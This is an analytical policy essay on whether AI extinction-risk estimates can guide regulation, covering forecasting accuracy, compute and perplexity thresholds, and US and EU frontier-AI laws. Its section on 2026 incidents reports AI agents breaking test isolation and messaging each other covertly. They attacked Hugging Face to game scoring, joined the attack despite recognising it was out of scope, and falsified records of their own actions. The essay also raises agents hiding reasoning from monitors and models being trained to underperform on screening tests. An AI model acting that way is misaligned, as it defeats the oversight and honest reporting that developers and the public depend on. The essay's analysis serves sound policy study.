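The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys by having participants debate their forecasts. In the summer and autumn of 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. Participants made forecasts, exchanged reasons in teams for several months and revised their answers, and they could win prizes for arguments that others found persuasive. Vox called the institute's work one of the most promising approaches to resolving disagreements about AI.

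The two groups still disagreed after the arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, so its figures leave out a future in which billions of people live under permanent AI control. The AI Impacts survey included that outcome, which may explain some of the difference between its 5% and the experts' 3%.

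The institute then ran a smaller project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After weeks of discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups expected very powerful AI within the century. They disagreed mostly about how fast it would then change the world, whether it would develop dangerous goals, and how well people would respond.

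### How good have the forecasters been?

Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction against the outcome, but the kinds of people who make them have also forecast AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

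Some of the errors were very large. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and expected faster progress than most of his fellow panellists, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2035 and the experts around 2030, but it won one in 2025.

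Forecasts over shorter periods look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for two of five tests were basically right and those for two others were fairly close. On the fifth, a test of hacking ability called Cybench, forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. These forecasts covered only about a year, whereas many of the ones Todd scored covered a longer period. A law on training runs has to last for years, so lawmakers need longer forecasts, which are harder to get right.

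People who expected slow progress in AI have recently been wrong again and again, which weakens the case for dismissing the danger because powerful AI is far away. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes that case in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that making language models larger won't be nearly enough, and that the idea of AI improving itself is an old piece of futurism. He could still be right, because a high score in mathematics does not prove that superintelligence is near. But a government would be taking a chance if it relied on predictions of slow progress.

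The record of predicting AI progress is much weaker evidence about extinction. For rapid progress to lead to extinction, an AI system would also need a lasting harmful goal, its developers would have to miss it or fail to correct it, and the system would have to defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Mathematics tests don't measure how likely any of these steps is. Company leaders may have predicted progress well because they see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, but that gives them no special insight into whether humanity could survive a takeover.

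Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though AI became far more capable than they expected. Extinction would be an effect on the world, so skill at predicting effects may be more relevant than skill at predicting capabilities. But two years without a large economic effect is only weak evidence about what could happen over decades.

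The errors do give superforecasters a reason to reconsider their 0.38%. Any of them who gave a low figure because they thought AI would advance slowly should now raise it, perhaps by a lot. Those who expected powerful AI all along and trusted people to control it have less reason to change their minds.

### The case against using the numbers

The best-known argument against basing policy on these estimates is a 2024 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider the possible ways to justify such a probability and conclude that none of them works for AI.

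An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash by counting crashes among similar drivers. Estimating the risk from AI this way would require a reference class of similar past cases, but no species has ever built a machine more intelligent than itself. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* proposes starting from the fact that humans have gone extinct zero times. But any living human would find zero extinctions, however dangerous the past had been. Someone else could start from the fact that nearly all species that ever lived have died out, and get a much higher estimate. Neither history shows which comparison is right for AI.

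A good theory can make it possible to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers can calculate the risk because they understand orbits, know roughly how many asteroids there are of each size, and can study the craters left by earlier impacts. There is no comparable theory of how AI systems acquire goals or how a conflict with them would go.

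That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can have hunches about extinction, but they object when a hunch appears as a percentage and readers take it for a measurement. Forecasters who are good at ordinary questions have earned trust by getting feedback on hundreds of them, but no one can get such feedback on extinction. Humanity gets only one attempt at building advanced AI, and showing that the experts' 3% is too high would take about 100 separate civilisations that all built it and survived. If 3% were correct, the chance of all 100 surviving would be just under 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

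Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that when a government in a liberal democracy restricts what people may do, it owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. Citizens can check the evidence behind a speed limit, but not a probability that depends on a forecaster's intuition. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to prefer policies that make sense whether the true risk is high or low.

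Supporters of regulation have a good reply to part of this, which is that a government can't avoid acting on some view of the risk, because allowing the training runs to continue is also a decision. A government that rejects a cap purely because of its cost is assuming that the cap would lower the risk by less than the break-even amount, even if nobody states that number. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the state needs a reason to forbid something but not to allow it. That answer works well for ordinary commercial freedom, but it is weaker when the activity could kill people who never agreed to it, because preventing harm to others is the most widely accepted reason for restricting anyone.

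The width of the range can itself favour precaution. Consider an official who thinks there is a 90% chance that the low estimates are right and the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and it is 10%. The official's overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

This is about eleven times the figure the official thinks is probably correct, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the official is wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that subjective estimates remain important inputs to policy, especially when some of the people who built the technology give high ones. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) makes the case without relying on a number, pointing out that public health, climate science and finance all prepare for rare disasters, and that Covid-19 showed the harm of overlooking them.

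However, the result of the averaging argument depends on the official's 10% weight on the pessimists, which is as much a judgement as the estimates themselves. Changing that weight to 1% lowers the average to about 0.2%. A campaigner could also raise the average just by announcing a higher figure. The effect of a restriction is uncertain too, because it could fail or backfire.

The estimates are good enough for some decisions. Nobody has enough evidence to be confident that the risk is zero, and a cheap reporting duty is easy to justify at almost any figure in the published range. But in Jones's model, whether to spend heavily or nothing depends on whether the risk is 10% or 1%, and reasonable people who have studied the question disagree about which is closer. Supporters of a cap or a ban need better evidence than a survey average, such as direct evidence of what AI systems do.

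### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, such as writing and running programs. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and were supposed to attack only the targets included in the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the breach mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) traces the lead-up to the breach back to May and puts the peak of the attack between 11 and 13 July.

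OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the events. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. A flaw in the test had made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents began to look for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some took charge of projects and handed out work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

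The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could get a passing mark for tasks they had not solved. Early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Some agents joined the attack even though their written reasoning identified it as outside their assignment. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and they succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

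METR acknowledges the limits of this work. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did not cover the earlier events or check OpenAI's own report, and their records were missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published version, though the investigators said it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

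Other companies have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described agents escaping from their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had recorded dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones.

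These cases make one part of the argument for regulation much stronger, because they show that developers can't reliably make their agents stay within limits, even in a test they set up themselves, and that large numbers of agents can work together towards something nobody asked for. The attack also happened before release, with a model that customers would never have used, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it.

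That is still a long way from extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, a narrow goal that OpenAI had in effect given them. Much of the activity stopped when their runs ended, and no one has suggested that they were trying to gain lasting power or harm people. In a popular account, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the groups of agents as a series of secret AI "civilizations". The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted by Marcus (2026) in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must greatly improve their testing, but called Patel's summary dangerously misleading. Words like "civilization" make the agents' motives sound more human than the evidence supports, although a system can do serious damage without human motives.

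### What the incidents changed

Narayanan and Kapoor have revised some of their views in response. Their general position comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and reject treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They expect the largest effects to take decades, because companies and institutions are slow to change how they work. The word "normal" has caused some confusion, and they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

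Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit in their latest update, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. Hacking was also the area that the forecasters in Epoch AI's comparison got most wrong.

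They still see the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security failure. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it, and that companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. They want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies run themselves. They present such standards as a way to "pace the frontier", a phrase from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called for slower development after the incidents. Although they reject the extinction estimates, they now support a good deal of regulation.

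Many AI safety researchers interpret the same events as a failure of alignment that will get worse. As agents become more capable, they may learn to hide their reasoning, and security measures that work today may stop working. Kapoor and Narayanan expect danger to grow gradually and leave time to respond. They reply that the events fit this expectation, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. That fairly describes the known cases, but an agent that covered its tracks well would not be among them, so those cases can't show how common successful concealment is. Fortune reports that OpenAI's main improvements since the attack include closer monitoring of agents' written reasoning. This monitoring would be less useful if agents learned to leave out the important parts.

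A rough calculation shows why the incidents haven't produced agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that events like these are three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in a world that is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, someone who started at 1% should move to about 3%, and someone who started at 20% should move to about 43%. Both should be more worried, but the gap between them will grow from 19 percentage points to about 40. Someone who thinks careless security would have led to the same events in either world should use a factor close to one and hardly change their estimate.

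Policy researchers have also become more interested in the question. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent dangers while still working to understand the existential one. In September 2026, Brookings asked scholars from across its departments to address the danger and the regulation needed to prevent it (*Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*). The same month, Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* discussed the worry that fears of extinction overshadow immediate threats.

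Lawmakers can justify some rules without deciding whose risk estimate is right. Requiring developers to isolate agents during tests, report escapes and admit outside investigators would help against ordinary cyberattacks even if AI could never cause extinction. If the pessimists are right, it would also give warning of something worse, and the reports would supply evidence that surveys can't. A ban on large training runs is harder to defend on these grounds, because better security might have prevented every incident so far without stopping any runs.

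## Is computing power the right thing to regulate?

A law on dangerous AI has to specify which models it covers, but nobody knows whether a model is dangerous until someone has built and tested it. The fourth premise of the argument for restriction is that dangerous systems take very large training runs. If so, a law can cover every run above a certain number of FLOP. The US government adopted such a compute threshold in 2023, and the EU did so in 2024. The idea looks weaker now than it did then, mainly because developers have learned to get much more capability out of each operation.

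### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the standard case for regulating computing power. Scaling experiments have shown that a model's loss falls predictably as its developer uses more computation, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. More people also rely on it, so its failures matter more.

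Computing power can also be calculated before training starts. The developer has already chosen the number of parameters and training tokens, and those two numbers are enough to work out the size of the run. Officials have to wait much longer to find out how many people use a model or what it can do.

Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or model. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, so a government that wants to know who could carry out a huge run can start with a short list of buyers.

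A high threshold exempts most developers because large training runs are expensive. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and rental price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an Institute for Law & AI article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, counts this exemption among the main attractions of a threshold because universities, small companies and individual researchers would stay outside the rules.

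In both papers, the threshold determines which models get further scrutiny, not which models may exist. Heim and Koessler would use it as an "initial filter". A developer above the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine what happens next. Pistillo and colleagues want lawmakers to build in a way to update the threshold.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written soon after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, gives the example of a threshold set just above the size of GPT-4. Developers would test every larger model for abilities such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. If the next generation turned out harmless, lawmakers could raise the threshold and wait for the generation after that.

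A filter that selects large models for testing can tolerate flagging some harmless ones, because their developers lose only the price of the tests. A cap has no testing stage, so developers could never train those harmless models.

### What the count leaves out

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role of thresholds in actual laws, where they mostly trigger reports and tests. That is a good answer for large models that turn out to be harmless, but not for dangerous small models, because the threshold doesn't trigger tests for models below it. Heim and Koessler accept that some such models could pose significant risks, and would leave them partly to other laws.

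Post-training is one way for a small run to produce a strong model. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training. In 2024, fine-tuning a model usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training it, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Other companies also kept fine-tuning finished models, so regulators would have had to recalculate the total each time. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. By those estimates, a model pre-trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one pre-trained with 10^26 or more.

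The recommendation to leave post-training out looks worse now than when it was made. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The figures rest on a small amount of test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. But Mowshowitz's conclusion is consistent with other evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of many tests grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as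 in the two years before, and the change came around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning.

Regulators can deal with this by counting the computing power used at every stage. The preamble to the EU's AI Act already does so, and it includes the generation of artificial training data.

A company can get better results from a finished model, without adding to its training compute, by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Transformer suggests that a law could count inference as well. But inference is harder to count than training because nobody knows before release how much a model will be used, and a popular, harmless chatbot may use far more inference than a dangerous prototype inside a laboratory.

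A third gap comes from distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose the teacher uses 400 billion parameters per token and writes a trillion tokens of worked answers, and a developer trains a student with 30 billion parameters on them:

writing the answers: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

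The student's training total is about 10^24 FLOP, including the artificial data, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for heavier duties. The teacher's own training may have used a hundred times more, but it doesn't count towards the student's total. The student will usually be weaker than the teacher, and its developer needs access to the teacher. Distillation therefore does more to undermine a law meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading than one meant to detect them when they first appear.

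### How fast does a threshold go out of date?

Algorithmic progress is the most serious objection, because it affects every model, including those whose developers are not trying to avoid the rules. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones, so the paper combines the results of many tests into a single scale of ability.

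If that continues, the computation needed after *t* years for something that takes 10^26 FLOP today is

10^26 / 6^t

The last column of the table keeps DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation fixed, so it leaves out any further fall in the price of chips.

| Time from now | FLOP needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | $170 million |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | $28 million |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4.7 million |
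| 2.6 years | 9.5 × 10^23 | $1.6 million |

In well under three years, a university department would be able to afford a capability that only a handful of companies can afford now. A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations would still cover the first models with that capability, but not the many later ones trained with less computing power.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. At threefold a year, the fall to 10^24 would take 4.2 years. Estimates also depend on which models researchers compare. If the earlier model used much more computation than its rivals needed to reach the same level of ability, progress will look faster than it was. Small developers would also have to know the new methods, many of which the leading companies keep secret, and some of these methods may only help in very large runs. These are reasons to expect a delay before small developers catch up, but they don't make a fixed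 threshold safe for long.

Heim and Koessler expected the problem, but thought it would develop gradually. They also argued that thresholds are hard to get round, because a developer who uses less computation ends up with a weaker model. They distinguished using better methods from deliberately evading the threshold, which matters for deciding whom to punish but less for safety, since the model is just as capable either way.

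The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, while other powerful models fall below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of them will be ordinary commercial models by then.

Heim and Koessler explain that lawmakers may have reasons to move a threshold in either direction. They might lower it as better methods reduce the computation needed for a given danger, or raise it if the models just above it prove harmless or it starts to burden small companies. Setting the threshold at a fixed fraction of the largest run to date would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would then rise every year even as dangerous models required less computation.

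### What Anthropic disclosed

Until December 2026, supporters of thresholds could answer that all this applied only to those catching up with the leaders. The most capable models still came from the largest training runs, so a high threshold would cover the first model to pose a new danger. Transformer relied on this pattern in 2024, when it wrote that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

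Kaplan's disclosure that most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP undermined that answer, because some of those models had advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of their size had usually been too high. The forum user backslashN adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that many used considerably less and that, according to a later clarification, the figure includes post-training. Counting every stage of training would therefore not bring these models above 10^26 FLOP, which is the threshold in California's current law and was the threshold in the 2023 US order that President Trump revoked in 2025.

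Grok 4's training run used at least five times as much compute as the runs for most of these Claude models. A regulator who ranked models by training compute would have put Grok 4 first and given much less attention to some models that were setting records.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, probably did exceed 10^26. He guesses that the first version of Fable took 3 × 10^26, and that a developer using methods discovered since then could match it with about 10^26. If he is right, a 10^26 threshold would have covered the original, but within a year a developer could have trained an equally capable model with computing power close to the threshold. These are an outsider's guesses, and Kaplan says outsiders tend to guess too high.

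Some advocates of an international slowdown took the disclosure as bad news, because their plans depend on monitoring large groups of chips. If frontier training needs less computation than they believed, a project is easier to hide and a pause can't last as long.

The obvious response is to lower the threshold to 10^25. A draft bill that circulated in Congress in October 2026 would do so, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill, which he said Anthropic had written, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That seems exaggerated for now, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million at DeepSeek-V3's price, and most start-ups build on other companies' models rather than training their own from scratch. But the cost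 will keep falling, and Kumar and Manning's forecast supports the more modest claim that such a threshold will soon reach far beyond a few leading companies.

How much an imprecise computing-power threshold matters depends on what the law requires of developers above it. If they only have to fill in a form, lawmakers can set the threshold low and accept some pointless paperwork. If they need a licence or have to stop, a low threshold would block a lot of harmless work, while a high one would leave some of the most capable models unregulated.

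### Could tests replace the threshold?

The main alternative is to regulate AI systems based on their actual risks. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, raised it when he vetoed the 2024 bill, which covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. He asked whether the law should be based on the cost and size of a training run at all.

Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to danger than the amount of computation used to train it, but regulators still have to decide which models to test. Transformer argues that without a threshold every new model would need a full set of tests, which would waste effort on thousands of models that clearly pose no danger and could ruin start-ups while barely affecting the largest companies. If thorough testing cost $500,000, it would add 0.3% to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations and about 30% to the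 cost of a run of 10^24.

This reply works against the most demanding version of testing, but a regulator could start with, for example, a standard set of questions that any developer can run in an afternoon, and require thorough tests only for models that score above a certain level. A scale like the one Ho and colleagues built might work for this. Because a score measures what a model can do, it would not go out of date as methods improved, as a count of FLOP would. But developers could train a model to do badly on the screening questions, and a model with a low general score could still have a dangerous skill.

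The burden on small developers is a current issue in California. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from November 2026, including state safety standards binding on all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of training and use. If lawmakers applied the testing rule to every company, they would have to decide how much a ten-person start-up should pay for the tests.

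Tests also come late, because nobody can test a model before its training starts, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Developers can examine unfinished versions during the run, which helps if dangerous abilities develop gradually, but Pistillo and colleagues note that performance sometimes leaps unexpectedly. Heim and Koessler conclude that capability tests measure risk better than compute does but can't be used for the initial selection of which models to scrutinize. They say the same of "effective compute", which multiplies the FLOP in a run by an estimate of how efficiently the developer used them. Regulators would need to know each company's secret methods to calculate it.

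### Limits on perplexity

The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed rest on a measure somewhere between computation and ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that companies should compare how well their models do it. The measure is perplexity, which is another way of writing the pre-training loss:

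perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Under a shared limit, companies would agree not to go below a set perplexity for the time being.

A limit on pre-training loss has a great advantage over a compute threshold, because better pre-training methods don't weaken it. A company that learns to reach the same loss with a sixth of the computation saves money but still has to stop at the same loss. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's figures in reply, agrees that pre-training loss is an excellent research tool and helps to predict how strong a model will be.

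He is much less keen on using it as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, which is a large part of what makes current models capable, and companies under such a limit would put more effort into that part of training. He also thinks the limit would be easy to game.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of the first problem. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured their perplexity before post-training on text from after their training, and compared it with their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. So 52% of the usual progress continued without any improvement in perplexity, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%.

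If the leading companies are similar, a strict limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume this, because companies that could no longer improve pre-training would work harder on everything else. A year under the limit would then bring at least six months of ordinary progress, and perhaps much more. The slowdown could still be useful if safety researchers needed the time.

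Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a developer could game a perplexity limit with the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives every word containing a Z zero probability, so its perplexity on normal English is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once. Blending the model's predictions half and half with random guesses would be less obvious. That would nearly double the perplexity without changing the model's first choice of token, and the developer could remove the guesses afterwards.

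Even honest companies would get different scores for reasons unrelated to ability, because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could solve much of this with a shared set of test texts, and that auditors should have access to the training code. A regulator would then need far more access to a company's secrets than it needs to count chip-hours.

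Larsen and colleagues raise another problem that affects most ways of slowing AI down. While the limit held, researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody was allowed to use at full scale. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict that research as well. They support Pachocki's proposal even without that restriction, because they think a delay is worth having and companies could improve a flawed standard once they had agreed on one.

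### Rules for companies, activities and uses

A government could also regulate large AI companies as a whole, whatever the size of each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The rules would apply to companies that spent more than a certain amount on AI research and development, and would govern their general conduct, such as their security and how they handle risks. The question is still open in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a later Carnegie report on California's law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

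Kaplan's disclosure considerably strengthens the case for this proposal. A rule that covered Anthropic as a company would have applied to all its 2026 models, however little computation they took. This kind of rule could also cover unreleased research prototypes, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Small developers would be exempt without anyone counting FLOP.

The exemption is also the main weakness. If the cost of a given capability falls sixfold a year, a company with a few million dollars will eventually be able to train what only the largest companies can train now, while remaining exempt. A large company might also move risky work to a smaller partner, so the law would have to treat connected companies as one. Company-based rules make sense if the main worry is the first appearance of a dangerous system, but they do little to limit its spread.

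One of California's November recommendations would let the state cap a particular activity, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. This rule would directly address something many researchers fear, and a company couldn't avoid it by training more efficiently. But AI systems already do much of the routine work in AI research, so inspectors would have to decide when human involvement had become too small to count.

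Rules on use apply when somebody uses a model, for instance in hiring or medical diagnosis, and not when a developer trains it. They place no burden on research, and lawmakers can match them to harms that people already understand. Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules shouldn't depend on training compute. For existential risk, though, rules on use have a gap. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model will ignore them, and a system that escapes during training has no user to regulate. They may be enough for someone who thinks that loss of control is very unlikely, but anyone who accepts the first premise of the argument for restriction will want rules that apply earlier.

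A testing law can combine these approaches. It could cover any model that is trained with more than a certain number of FLOP, gets a high score on a screening test or comes from a company that spends enough on AI. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users as a criterion, to cover the most widely used models. Each criterion covers models that the others miss, but also leads to some unnecessary tests.

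This helps less with a cap, because a developer has to know before starting a run whether it is legal. Test scores and user numbers come too late, so the cap would have to be based on computation or a forecast of perplexity. If the sixfold estimate is right, a cap that started at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall below the size of the DeepSeek-V3 run within two years just to keep capabilities where they are.

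## What do existing laws require, and whom do they cover?

The main American and European laws on frontier models impose reporting and testing requirements, the two mildest degrees of regulation. None caps the size of a training run or requires a licence to start one. The table also includes an order that President Trump revoked and a bill that California's governor vetoed.

| Measure | Trigger | Harm it names | Highest penalty | Status |
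|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health | None of its own | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | 10% of the run's computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
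| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | "Systemic risk" to health, safety, rights or society | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with full enforcement powers since August 2026 |

### The revoked order and the vetoed bill

President Biden's order required companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the run, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and what their safety tests had found. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The dangers listed in the order included a model that could evade human control through deception. The order did not give officials the power to stop a run.

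Because the order rested on presidential authority, the next president could cancel it without Congress. Trump did so on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, as the first model above the duty's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

SB 1047 would have gone much further, because its duties began before training. A developer would first have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. The bill would also have covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. For a run costing $850 million, roughly what training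 Grok 4 would cost at DeepSeek's prices, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $85 million.

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed it because it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed.

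His objections imply different policies. If the risk depends on where a model is used, the state should regulate use, but if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, it should cover more models. Kaplan's disclosure that some record-setting Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train has since made the worry about smaller models more convincing. But the veto didn't bring those models under any rule, and it left California without a frontier safety law for another fifteen months.

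### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that it leaves out the earlier bill's safety procedures before training, annual audits, shutdown requirement and cost-based penalties. Legislators had weakened SB 53 further to satisfy opponents. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and exempted models below the compute threshold.

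California's SB 53 (full text in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has started such a run. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

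Large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models' parameters, use outside evaluators and manage models inside the company. They must follow the framework, review it every year and explain significant changes within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

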